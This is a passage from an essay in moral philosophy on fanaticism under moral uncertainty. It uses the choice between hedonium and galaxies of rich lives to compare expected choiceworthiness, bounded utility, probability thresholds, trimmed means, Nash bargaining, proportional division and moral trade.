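Fanatics are also committed to strange preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, given a few weak assumptions, a fanatic must prefer some gambles to every one of their possible outcomes. The classic example is the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss. Every possible prize is finite, but the expected value is infinite. A player with unlimited appetite for value will therefore want to exchange whatever she wins for another game. She will always accept that exchange for a small fee, although she could have had the second game from the start without paying. She might also pay not to learn what she has won.

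These problems arise only for people who face prizes without limit. Someone who thinks k is exactly 1,000 can bet on hedonium at a probability of 0.6 percent without ever facing such prizes. The problems do count against a defender of hedonium who plans to raise k whenever the probability falls.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, rejects the demand to choose between the three kinds of theory. He treats formal decision theory as an optional tool that breaks when the values are huge, and he thinks any paradoxes it leads to count against the theory. This is a reasonable attitude to the mugger, but it leaves open what to do about the galaxies, where the values are huge whichever option one takes. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, challenges this sort of confidence, arguing that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in full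 generality.

MacAskill and colleagues respond that fanaticism is a general problem about uncertainty, so whatever solves it for factual uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker, who also rejects normalization, tests this claim by trying the main solutions one at a time.

### Bounded value

If value approaches a ceiling as more of a good thing is added, no mugger can promise more than that ceiling. This solves the problem for a person whose own preferences have a limit. Someone can rationally prefer a million dollars for certain to a minuscule chance of unlimited wealth, since each extra dollar matters less to her.

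A moral theory's limits don't depend on the chooser's preferences, however. Baker points out that a total view has no upper limit on value, and quotes Bradley Monton's remark that the well-being of added orphans matters "just as much" as that of the orphans already considered. We could devise a theory on which the reasons to help people level off as the numbers grow, but we would then have to divide our credence between that theory and the unlimited one. As long as we give the unlimited version some credence, it can still dominate expected choiceworthiness.

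He also considers the argument that a moral theory specifies which preferences are fitting, so if rational preferences must have a ceiling, every theory worth considering has one too. He replies that it seems rational to value each happy day equally, however many one has had. Even someone who doubts this can't be certain it is false.

The hedonium calculation already allows for the possibility that value is bounded. The 0.6 percent figure includes a 50 percent credence that value adds up without limit, and only that half counts in hedonium's favour. Reducing the figure again because value may be bounded would count the same possibility twice. If only the rival theory's value were bounded, the case for hedonium would be stronger.

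Bounded value also has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the value of saving lives has a ceiling, then there is some number of lives such that saving them with a given probability is better than saving any larger number with 99 percent of that probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.

### Aversion to risk

We can also leave the theories without ceilings and change how a person responds to risk. On Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, someone might square the probability of a good outcome before multiplying it by the outcome's value, so that an even chance of 10 is worth 2.5 instead of 5. A compounded credence of 0.006 would then count as 0.000036, and k would have to exceed about 28,000 instead of 167. But Baker points out that this only raises the stakes needed for fanaticism, because a large enough prize still decides the choice unless the rule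 reduces small probabilities to zero.

A utility function with a ceiling does better. Baker uses U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100), where x is choiceworthiness and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Utility nearly equals choiceworthiness when x is small and levels off towards 100 as x grows. In his example, a person has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one.

| Option | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected utility |
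|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 5 | about 10 | about 9.97 |
| Second option | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 | about 5 |

Under MEC she should choose the second option, although she is 99.999 percent sure that the first is right. If she maximizes expected utility instead, she should choose the first, because the million counts as 100 and adds only 0.001 to the second option's total.

We can apply the same function to hedonium, with a compounded credence of 0.006, k at 1,000 and the rich-lives future worth 1 on both theories. Hedonium's expected utility is 0.6 and the rich-lives future's is about 1, so she should choose rich lives. Raising k doesn't change this, because hedonium can contribute at most 0.6 percent of the ceiling. She refuses the bet whenever she thinks the rich-lives future is worth more than that. Perhaps the most natural reason to refuse a bet at that probability is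 the belief that galaxies full of happy people are already a considerable part of everything worth having.

But the verdict now depends on the size of the universe. If there were a tenth as many galaxies, the rich-lives future would be worth 0.1 and hedonium 100, with a utility of about 76. Hedonium's expected utility would be about 0.46, against 0.1 for the rich-lives future, so she should choose hedonium. Under MEC the size of the universe cancelled out, but here she should choose hedonium in a small universe and rich lives in a large one.

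Baker's own objection is that a ceiling hides real differences in stakes. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.49 in a theory on which option A is worth 100,000 and option B nothing, and 0.51 in a theory on which B is worth 10,000 and A nothing. Intuitively, she should choose A, because ten times as much is at stake if the first theory is true. But both prizes are so close to the ceiling that each has a utility of about 100, so B has the higher expected utility, about 51 to A's 49. A higher ceiling would fix this case, but the same problem would arise with larger numbers.

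### Ignoring small probabilities

Another solution is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Defenders of this approach have to explain why the threshold falls where it does, and the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. With a threshold of 0.1 percent, a compounded credence of 0.6 percent would count, but if we split it evenly among ten slightly different versions of hedonism, each would have 0.06 percent and all ten would drop out.

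Ignoring small probabilities can also be dangerous. Yoaav Isaacs objects that, if we ignored them, a lottery offering a tiny chance of doom and otherwise a penny would be as good as a free penny. Small risks also add up. Someone who ignores an independent 0.1 percent risk of disaster on each of a thousand occasions has about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. This point is weaker for hedonism, because a thousand decisions based on the same moral theory are not independent, and all of them lose if the theory is false.

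A threshold low enough to be plausible wouldn't exclude hedonium. Someone who ignores only probabilities below one in a trillion still has to consider hedonium at a probability of one in a billion. To exclude it at 0.6 percent, she would need a threshold so high that she could also ignore a 0.5 percent chance that an operation will kill her.

### Theories we know to be false

Under knowledge-first decision theory, people should ignore possibilities that they know to be false, even if they give them some credence. A victim plausibly knows that the mugger has no godlike powers, so she can keep her wallet. Baker argues that we don't know high-stakes moral theories to be false. He doubts that anyone knows that every absolute moral prohibition is mistaken, since Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe defended some. He also thinks nobody knows that total consequentialism is false. Total hedonism is harder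 to defend than total consequentialism in general, but about one in eight philosophers lean towards hedonism about well-being, so few people could claim to know that total hedonism is false.

This escape may work better for the parts of the hedonium argument that aren't moral. If an engineer proposed a design that no theory of consciousness supports, we might know that it wouldn't feel anything. We could then set it aside without calculating how good it would be if it did.

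### Being unsure about the escape

Even if one of these ways of avoiding fanaticism is correct, a careful person won't be certain that it is. Baker asks what she should do if she is unsure whether to maximize expected choiceworthiness or expected utility with a ceiling. In his example, the first option scores 10 on the first rule and 9.97 on the second, while the second option scores 15 and 5. If we increase the payoff under the fanatical theory, the second option's score rises without limit on the first rule and barely changes on the second. So if she weighs the two rules by their stakes, the first rule eventually determines her choice, and fanaticism recurs when she chooses between rules.

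This could happen quickly with hedonium. In the example above, hedonium beat rich lives by 6 to 1 under MEC and lost by 0.6 to 1 under the utility function. If we average these scores, weighted by credence, which assumes that they share a scale, a credence of about 7.4 percent in MEC is enough to favour hedonium. Baker says that nobody has a theory for choosing between such rules, so neither his table nor this calculation settles what to do.

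One way to avoid fanaticism is to be an externalist about decision theory but not about morality. On this view, a person should act on the correct decision theory even if she is unsure which one is correct or believes a different one. Baker sketches this view without endorsing it. It must also hold that the "ought" of moral uncertainty is a matter of rationality, that one decision theory covers both moral and factual uncertainty, and that this theory isn't fanatical.

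A critic will ask why uncertainty about morality should affect what people ought to do if uncertainty about decision theory doesn't. One possible answer is that we have to stop somewhere, or else we would need a rule for choosing between rules, another for choosing between those rules, and so on. Weatherson uses the same regress to argue against taking moral uncertainty into account at all. But the regress may be less of a problem than it looks, because Philip Trammell has proved that, under moderately strong assumptions, the different rules eventually agree about the options as one goes up the levels (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The verdict they agree on may still not be moderate.

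A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog applies the worry to value itself. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, imagines someone who thinks it equally likely that value has a ceiling and that it doesn't. She can have one of three things:

- A: 50,000 units of value if there is a ceiling.
- B: 10 billion units if there isn't.
- C: a 1 in 10^100 chance of infinite value if there isn't.

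B seems better than A, since it offers far more value with the same probability. If value is unlimited and she maximizes its expectation, C is better than B. By transitivity, C is better than A. To avoid this conclusion, she has to give up transitivity or prefer 50,000 units to 10 billion. The post extends the argument to people who think fanaticism is probably false and to those who ignore small probabilities. It concludes that anyone who is unsure should mostly behave like a fanatic.

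In a comment on the post, Michael O'Connor replied that this treats value as something we can count, like apples. He wrote that we appraise a life or weigh an action's importance without tallying units of anything, and that even if each theory did give us numbers, the argument would need them to be on a shared scale. Bentham's Bulldog answered that the argument needs only some cases in which one thing is clearly better on one theory than another thing is on the other, such as when the first involves trillions of people and the second involves thousands.

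O'Connor seems right that this is still a comparison between theories. B is clearly better than A if a happy life has about the same value whether or not there is a ceiling. But someone could instead assume that the best possible future has the same value on both theories, and then 50,000 units with a ceiling might be worth more than 10 billion without one. His claim that value isn't countable goes further than he needs, since it would also prevent people from comparing risks to one life with risks to a thousand. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the argument probably doesn't work between consequentialism and deontology, because their units are so different. If the argument succeeds, it favours whichever unlimited theory offers the largest prize, which need not be hedonism.

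### A measure of fanaticism

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, the computer scientists Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) define how fanatical a rule is. A rule is k-fanatical if, for any set of moral theories and options, we can add theories with a total credence of at most k that completely determine the ranking of the options, whatever the original theories recommend. (This k is a credence, not the value ratio.) They call a rule Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every k above zero, and they prove that MEC is Pascalian.

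One example is a firefighting robot that can save a person in the room on the right, or break down the door on the left, behind which there is an even chance of finding four people. The robot has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism, on which going left scores −1 and going right scores −2. It has 1 percent credence in a form of deontology, on which going left scores −10,000 and going right scores −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so under MEC the robot should go right.

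Szabo and colleagues propose the trimmed mean instead. For each option, it discards the highest and lowest scores, up to a fixed share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. If the robot trims 10 percent at each end, it ignores the deontological scores and goes left. Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is fanatical for every credence above the share it trims and for none at or below it. Choosing the option with the highest median score, which amounts to trimming almost everything, is never fanatical. But then a theory with more than half the credence always determines the choice, however much is at stake according to the others.

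With a 10 percent trim, a small change in moral credence can reverse the verdict on hedonium. If k is 1,000 and the design credence is 0.06, hedonium is worth 60 on total hedonism. A chooser whose credence in total hedonism is 10 percent discards that score, and rich lives win easily. If her credence is 11 percent, discarding the score would exceed the 10 percent limit, so hedonium wins with 6.6 against 1 for rich lives.

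The result also depends on how we count theories. If the same 11 percent is split among eleven versions of total hedonism with 1 percent each, she discards ten of them. Hedonium then scores 0.6 and rich lives about 0.9, so rich lives win. Tracy's 98 versions of prioritarianism raised the same difficulty for My Favourite Theory. Szabo and colleagues suggest moderate trimming as a compromise and leave open how much credence should count as low.

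### Amplified theories

On the universal scale, multiplying all of a theory's values by a thousand gives a separate theory with the same verdicts. MacAskill and colleagues call the new theory an amplification of the first. On an amplified version of total hedonism, hedonium is still k times as valuable as rich lives.

Baker argues that we can't rule out even extreme amplifications. Philosophers usually choose between theories by their verdicts, explanations and simplicity, and an amplified theory does as well as the original on all of these. That leaves only raw intuition, which isn't strong enough to exclude every amplification.

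He adds an argument from margins for error. Someone who glances at a hall containing exactly fifty people doesn't know that it contains at least fifty, because she would have thought the same if there had been forty-nine. Similarly, if amplifications count as fanatical from a certain size upwards, nobody knows from its fanaticism that the one exactly at the limit is false, since they could easily have thought the same of one just below it. But this argument covers only theories near the limit, so someone could accept it and still claim to know that an amplification a trillion times larger is false. His case therefore depends mostly on the argument that nothing besides intuition favours the original.

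Amplification also works against hedonism, because every rival theory has amplified versions too, and these raise w, the value of the rich-lives future in hedonist units. Suppose the chooser gives one thousandth of her credence in each theory to an amplified version and the rest to the original. The table shows the results when k is 1,000 and the design credence is 0.06 (the numbers are illustrative).

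| Stakes on amplified hedonism | Stakes on amplified rival | w | Break-even moral credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million times | 1 million times | 1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million times | 1 billion times | about 1,000 | about 94% |
| 1 billion times | 1 million times | about 0.001 | about 0.002% |

If she amplifies both theories equally, the amplifications cancel and the original result is unchanged. If she amplifies one theory more, that theory determines her choice, even though she gives its amplified version only a thousandth of her credence in the theory. The value of pleasure gives her no more reason to amplify hedonism than the value of friendship gives her to amplify a theory that values friendship. Total hedonism has an advantage in k, but k compares two futures within one theory and doesn't measure how much weight that theory should have against others.

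So to claim that hedonism dominates, we need a reason to treat the amplifications evenly. The most natural one is that we have no evidence favouring larger stakes on either side. But if the amplifications have no limit, treating them evenly can fail to give a value for w. Suppose that credence halves each time the stakes rise tenfold. Each step then contributes five times as much to the average as the last, so the average stakes on both theories are infinite and their ratio is undefined.

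Another response is to accept Riedener's comparativism, under which a theory cannot have a separate version with higher stakes. This removes the problem, but it also removes the universal scale, so the chooser has to find w in some other way.

### Infinite stakes

Some theories seem to involve infinite stakes. On an absolutist theory, murder might be infinitely bad. On a total view, a world with infinitely many happy people is infinitely good. If a person gives some credence to a theory on which an option is infinitely good and some to one on which it is infinitely bad, the option's expected choiceworthiness is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues admit that, unless someone solves this problem, it "simply breaks MEC".

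An agent could choose the option with the highest probability of an infinitely good outcome minus the probability of an infinitely bad one. But Baker objects that she would then ignore every finite good, and could accept a near certainty of enormous suffering for a tiny chance of infinite value. Replacing ordinary infinity with surreal numbers, which allow infinite quantities of different sizes, makes the expected values well defined but doesn't prevent fanaticism, because any ordinary probability of an infinite good is still worth more than any finite good.

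Infinite stakes give hedonium no special advantage. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy beings, it is infinitely good in total whether or not we convert our galaxies to hedonium, so a total hedonist would have to compare the parts that we can change. If someone could keep minds running forever, as in Dyson's Wager, rich lives could also be infinitely good on theories that value them. Baker points out that anyone who accepts fanaticism and infinite stakes would have to spend her time looking for the theories with the highest infinities, which would lead her from philosophy to comparative religion and mysticism.

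## Rules that divide resources instead of maximizing

Several philosophers have looked for rules that prevent fanaticism or make it rarer. A morally uncertain person might follow a single theory, imagine that representatives of her theories vote or bargain, or give each theory a share of her resources. The galaxies could be shared this way, with some becoming hedonium and others holding rich lives, but MEC almost never recommends sharing when both theories are linear.

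### One favourite or a parliament

My Favourite Theory, the rule of acting on the moral theory one thinks most likely, needs no common scale for comparing theories. Gustafsson observes that many people already live this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly. Under this rule, someone with 10 percent credence in total hedonism and 90 percent in one rival theory should choose rich lives, whether k is 10 or a trillion.

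This protects rich lives only while the theories that value them agree. Suppose instead that she has 30 percent credence in total hedonism and divides the rest equally among ten pluralist theories, which weigh friendship, knowledge and freedom differently. Hedonism is then her favourite theory, since each pluralist theory has only 7 percent. She should turn every galaxy into hedonium, although she is 70 percent sure that this would be a terrible waste. Gustafsson and Torpman's own principle doesn't let her count the ten theories as one, because they would recommend different societies. Pluralists face this problem more than hedonists do, because hedonists have no such weights to disagree about.

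Gustafsson answers the similar case of Tracy and her 98 versions of prioritarianism. If those versions belong together, there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and a defender of the rule can adopt it. He adds that arbitrary details, such as an exact weight, count against a theory, so a bias against theories that contain them may be justified. This second point doesn't help with hedonium, because the chooser has already allowed for arbitrary weights in giving each pluralist theory a credence of only 7 percent, and she still thinks it 70 percent likely that one of the ten is true. Gustafsson now rejects the rule because, in his example of the forthcoming paper, it leads to a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory.

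Nick Bostrom and others have suggested that a morally uncertain person should think of her theories as delegates to a parliament, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) report in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in 2021. In the simplest version, each theory has seats in proportion to her credence in it, and a majority decides. The ten pluralist delegations would then outvote the hedonists 70 to 30. But hedonists with only a few seats might get some galaxies by trading their votes on other questions. To say how many, we need an account of what the delegates would agree to.

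### Giving each theory its share

The most direct way to divide resources is by credence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine Jane, who is giving away her fortune. One theory she finds plausible favours deworming pills for distant children, and another favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credences, and point out that some large donors already do something like this. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a similar proposal, in which someone with 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health would give 60 percent of her donations to global health.

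Under MEC, however, Jane should give all her money to deworming if she has 60 percent credence in the theory that favours it and each theory rates its own charity five times as good per dollar as the other. If she gives d percent to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8d, which is highest when d is 100. Someone with 3 percent credence in total hedonism who instead divides 20 billion galaxies in proportion to her credences would turn 600 million of them into hedonium and leave the rest for rich lives.

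Splits can also be wasteful. In another of their examples, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the two cancel out. Bed nets are a worse use of money than the favourite programme on either theory, but better than nothing on both. If f, c and m are the shares she gives to fertility, contraception and malaria, Kaczmarek and colleagues use these scores:

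Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

The even split scores 0 on both theories, while giving everything to malaria scores 3 on both. Someone who gave half her resources to building hedonium and half to stopping it would make the same mistake. She would do better to spend everything on something both theories favour, such as relieving suffering that already exists.

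Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore treat proportional division as a starting point. In what they call the Moral Marketplace Theory, each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the resources equal to the person's credence in the theory. Representatives may spend their shares as they like, and they make a contract only if each expects to gain from it. Plant (2022) described an earlier version of this internal bargaining in *Wheeling and dealing*.

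Some choices about hedonium can't be divided, such as whether to dismantle the Earth to make it. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in her theory. The representatives can make contracts before the draw. With 10 percent credence in total hedonism and no contract, the Earth would have a 10 percent chance of being dismantled. Newberry and Ord object to deciding such things by chance. The alternative is to use the lottery only as a model and choose the option most likely to win, which here would leave the Earth intact. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about real randomizing, which one finds plausible and another finds wildly unattractive.

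### Bargaining over the galaxies

If representatives can gain from a contract, we need to know which one they would sign. John Nash's answer from 1950 is to multiply the bargainers' gains and choose the option with the largest product. A bargainer's gain is how much better the option is for her than the fallback, which is what happens if nobody agrees. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, the draft of their later paper, applied this to moral theories and raised each gain to the power of the credence in the theory. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, an option A and a fallback D:

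Nash product of A = (CW₁(A) − CW₁(D))^p₁ × (CW₂(A) − CW₂(D))^p₂

Suppose each theory values only its own share of the galaxies, in proportion to its size, and the fallback is worth 0 on both. If a fraction f goes to hedonium and p is the credence in total hedonism, the product is proportional to f^p × (1 − f)^(1 − p). Its logarithm, p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), has slope p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = p. The product is therefore largest when hedonism's share equals its credence. At 10 percent credence, giving hedonism a tenth of the galaxies yields a product of about 0.72, compared with 0.5 for an even split and 0 for giving either theory nothing.

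Multiplying all of hedonism's values by a million would multiply every product by the same number, so the split would not change. The rule therefore doesn't need w, the exchange rate between theories. Dividing a theory's credence between two identical copies also leaves the split unchanged, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's formula without the exponents, since credence already determines how much each representative owns. In their version, copying a theory gives it more weight when the representatives divide the gains from a contract.

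Bargaining also favours options that do fairly well on every theory. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, two options are each worth 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, and a third is worth 0.7 on both. If the fallback is worth 0 on both, bargaining chooses only the third option whenever the credence in each theory is between 30 and 70 percent. Suppose this option is a hybrid future in which people with friendships and projects also feel 70 percent of the pleasure that hedonium could produce. At 10 percent credence in hedonism, the best bargain uses a third of the galaxies for the hybrid, two thirds for rich lives and none for pure hedonium. This achieves 90 percent of the maximum value on the rival theory and 23 percent on hedonism. Using a tenth of the galaxies for hedonium and the rest for rich lives would also achieve 90 percent on the rival theory, but only 10 percent on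 hedonism. Nobody knows whether a hybrid that good is possible, because hedonium is efficient only by leaving out nearly everything friendships require.

### What happens without agreement

The bargain depends on the fallback, which is what would happen if the talks broke down. Real negotiations have an actual answer to this, but imaginary representatives have no obvious one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so we have to choose the fallback that leads to sensible advice. Their candidates include doing nothing, the lowest score available on each theory, and a lottery that picks each theory's best option with a probability equal to our credence in that theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the outcome in which every representative spends her own share.

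The table shows hedonium's share of the galaxies under Nash's rule with four fallbacks. The first, second and fourth rows use credence as an exponent, and the third uses the marketplace version. On hedonism, hedonium is worth 1,000, rich lives 1 and an empty universe 0. On the rival theory, rich lives are worth 1, and hedonium and an empty universe are worth 0. Dolorium, which produces the most pain, is worth −1,000 on both. These numbers are illustrative.

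| Fallback | Share at 10% credence in hedonism | Share at 1% credence |
|---|---|---|
| The worse of hedonium and rich lives, on each theory | 10% | 1% |
| An empty universe | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| Each representative spends her own share | 10% | 1% |
| A universe of dolorium | 100% | 100% |

With an empty universe as the fallback, hedonium's share is p − (1 − p)/(k − 1). This is above zero only if p × k is greater than 1, so if k were only 10, hedonium would get nothing at 10 percent credence. MEC favours hedonium under the same condition when rich lives are worth 1 on both theories. Above that threshold, MEC gives hedonium everything, while the share here grows gradually.

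In the last row, no representative wants the dolorium, but it still changes the bargain. By the rival theory's standards, replacing rich lives with hedonium is a very small loss compared with a universe of agony, so that theory's representative has a weak bargaining position. Hedonium gets nothing if the credence in hedonism is below 0.1 percent and everything if it is above about 0.2 percent, almost as under MEC. Bargaining therefore resists fanaticism only with a suitable fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found the general condition under which a low-credence theory can determine the whole allocation in this way.

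They give the example of a grant-maker choosing between three reasonable proposals and one to inject rats with thousands of random chemicals. The rat proposal should not affect his choice between the others. As a partial remedy, they suggest ignoring any option that could be improved on one theory without making it worse on another, then using the lowest remaining score on each theory as the fallback. This would exclude dolorium. Several reasonable fallbacks would still remain, and at k = 10 hedonium gets a tenth of the galaxies under some and none under others.

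### Rivals who need only one galaxy

In these bargains, every galaxy of rich lives has had equal value under the rival theory. Many people who dislike the thought of hedonium may care mainly about having one flourishing civilization. Suppose instead that rich lives in one galaxy out of 20 billion have all the value possible under the rival theory. Nash's product then rises as hedonium fills the other galaxies, because value increases under hedonism and stays the same under the rival theory. It falls if hedonium fills the last galaxy too. Hedonium therefore gets 19,999,999,999 galaxies, even if the credence in hedonism is one in a million.

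The next table shows how many galaxies become hedonium under this rule, MEC and proportional division. The chooser has 1 percent credence in hedonism. Under hedonism, a galaxy of hedonium is worth 60 after allowing for the chance that the design fails. Under the rival theory, the first galaxy of rich lives is worth 1. Neither theory values what the other favours, and the fallback for Nash bargaining is an empty universe.

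| Rival theory | MEC | Nash bargaining | Proportional division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every galaxy of rich lives is worth the same | None | 200 million | 200 million |
| One galaxy of rich lives is enough | All but one | All but one | Between 200 million and all but one |
| One is enough, and each galaxy of hedonium is worth −1 | None | A hundredth of one galaxy | 200 million |

MEC and bargaining agree in the second row. Under MEC, a galaxy of hedonium has an expected value of 0.6, which is less than the 0.99 for the first galaxy of rich lives but more than the zero for any other. If the chooser's credence rose to 2 percent, hedonium would be worth 1.2 in expectation, and MEC would give it the last galaxy too. Bargaining would still leave that galaxy alone, because a representative who gets nothing has no reason to agree. If everybody lives in that last galaxy, this difference matters more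 than all the galaxies the rules agree about.

This gives a better argument for Bostrom's preserve than the remark about fractions that Haggstrom criticized. Someone who is unsure about hedonism can keep the Milky Way as the share owed to theories on which the lives of existing people matter most. The argument fails if the rival theory also values filling distant galaxies with rich lives, because its representative would then want most of those galaxies.

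MEC and bargaining also stop agreeing if hedonium is bad on the rival theory. In the third row, each galaxy of hedonium has an expected gain of 0.6 and an expected loss of 0.99, so MEC creates none. With an empty universe as the fallback, the rival's representative would never accept more than one galaxy of hedonium, since any more would outweigh the good of her own galaxy. The best bargain allows a hundredth of a galaxy of hedonium and can leave nearly 20 billion galaxies empty. If the fallback were the lowest score on each theory, hedonium would get about 200 million galaxies.

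Proportional division gives 200 million galaxies in the third row because the hedonist's representative owns them, and the rival's representative can offer her only more hedonium. In the second row, the rival's representative has billions of galaxies she has no use for. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case in which George is torn between common-sense morality and Peter Singer's demanding utilitarianism. The common-sense representative doesn't mind whether George spends her share on a car or on bed nets, so either is acceptable. By the same reasoning, the chooser may turn the spare galaxies into hedonium or leave them empty, though leaving them empty gains nothing on any theory.

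### Losing the stakes again

Under proportional division, someone with 10 percent credence in total hedonism turns a tenth of the galaxies into hedonium whether k is a million or 1.1. If k is 1.1, she gives up two billion galaxies of rich lives, which are better than hedonium on a theory she finds 90 percent likely, to make those galaxies 10 percent more valuable according to hedonism. Kaczmarek and colleagues see the problem in a case about trapped animals, where a strict split of resources would kill all of them. Their contracts prevent this, but only because both sides gain. In the choice between hedonium and rich lives, the hedonist's representative gains nothing from giving up her galaxies, even when she values them only slightly more as hedonium.

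Nash bargaining does take account of how much a theory has at stake in one choice compared with another. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or use it to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. The donation matters much more on utilitarianism, and the killing matters much more on the common-sense theory. If she treats this as one decision, bargaining leads her to let the two die and spend the money on reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. If she treats it as two decisions, she should toss a coin for each, which gives an average score of 0 on both theories.

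The same applies to someone deciding what happens on Earth and in distant galaxies, if most of the stakes are in the galaxies according to hedonism and on Earth according to common sense. Taking the choices together allows an exchange, while taking them separately divides the Earth as well as the galaxies. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this dependence on grouping a serious flaw, because nobody can plan every choice at once and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. This is a sensible answer for Jenny, who can easily decide on her two choices together, but a civilization might decide what happens on Earth centuries before it reaches other galaxies, and might not yet be able to commit to anything about them.

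Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that Nash's formula, which multiplies the expected gains on each theory, treats turning a tenth of the galaxies into hedonium and taking a 10 percent chance of turning all of them into hedonium as equally good. People who want to split a charitable donation would rarely be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum. The gamble would be even worse with hedonium, since it might leave no rich lives anywhere. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, one that normalizes the theories, but in the published version of their paper they call the question open.

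### Changing what goes into the sum

Two other proposals still maximize an expectation but change the values it is calculated from. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, thinks MEC goes wrong by taking its numbers from moral theories. He would have people ask how strongly they would desire an option if a theory were true, given everything else they care about, then multiply each desire by their credence in that theory and add up the results. Because the desires belong to one person, they are already on one scale.

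He argues that this also prevents fanaticism between theories, which he calls swamping. Suppose someone has 5 percent credence in total hedonism and k is 1,000. If rich lives are worth 1 on both theories, hedonium scores 50 under MEC and rich lives score 1. But when she imagines that hedonism is true, she might find that she would want hedonium only ten times as much as rich lives. Hedonium then scores 0.5, so she should choose rich lives.

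Makins admits that this won't help everyone. If the decision-maker's desires follow hedonism all the way to a factor of 1,000, hedonium still scores 50, though he doubts that this is a problem for someone with such extreme desires. Strong motivational internalists, who think that judging something to be right always gives an overriding motive to do it, would also face swamping. The larger difficulty is that Makins's rule is for satisfying one's own desires. He accepts that a person who cares too little about morality may be rational and still deserve moral criticism. Someone deciding for a whole civilization may reasonably want to know whether her weak desire for hedonium is a good guide, and his rule doesn't settle that.

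Jennifer Rose Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) proposes dividing credence among moral hypotheses narrower than theories and maximizing expected value over those, to avoid comparing values between theories. Aboodi replied that the comparisons still need a justification, since the difficulty doesn't depend on whether the things compared are complete theories, though he also describes a way to put Carr's method into practice. A chooser might have 5 percent credence that a galaxy of hedonium is worth 1,000 galaxies of rich lives and 95 percent that it is worth nothing. Its expected value is then 50 galaxies of rich lives, so the low-probability hypothesis still determines the choice. Whether she can defend using one unit for both hypotheses depends, as with Aboodi's Inti and Extani, on where she got her figures.

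### Trade between people

The bargaining described so far happens within one uncertain person's mind. Different people can also trade with each other, and their credences don't determine what each of them gets. A convinced hedonist has no moral uncertainty to resolve, but she may control a few galaxies and need her neighbours' cooperation. Toby Ord uses the term "moral trade" for mutually beneficial deals between people with different moral views. If hedonists want as many galaxies as possible and other people mainly want to keep the nearby ones, both sides could do very well by trading.

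Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, argues that if only a narrow range of futures would count as mostly great, some kind of trade or compromise is the most likely way to reach one, though only under the right conditions. MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 percent, partly because of the essay's arguments.

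They don't expect better technology and more time to think to bring people into agreement. People with different theories of well-being agree today about goods such as health because health helps with almost everything. As technology improves, lives designed for pleasure will look less like lives designed to satisfy preferences, and might become an undifferentiated state of bliss with few preferences left. That also counts against the hybrid future, because as each theory's favourite option gets better, it becomes harder for a single way of life to come close to both.

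Real trade between people is vulnerable to threats in a way that imagined trade between moral theories isn't, because the fallback depends on what somebody would actually do. Suppose a group that is indifferent to suffering threatens to make dolorium unless hedonists hand over their galaxies. Hedonists would have more to lose from refusing than almost anyone, so they might have to give up nearly everything. A badly chosen fallback can do the same to a theory in an imagined trade, but real people can also try to prevent threats, for example by refusing on principle to give in or by enforcing laws against them. Existing people who want to keep the Milky Way would need similar protection. A single chooser would preserve it for them by following a rule the chooser accepts, but an agreement between groups would preserve it only as long as whoever controls the other galaxies complies.

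## Waiting for evidence before an irreversible choice

Even someone who follows MEC and whose calculations favour hedonium may do better to delay the decision. All the rules so far assume that she has to decide how to use the galaxies with the credences she has today. But research could change her credence in hedonism and her estimate of whether the design would work, and she couldn't easily use what she learned after building. People living rich lives in a galaxy can read new arguments and change course, whereas hedonium would contain nobody who could notice any mistake its designers had made.

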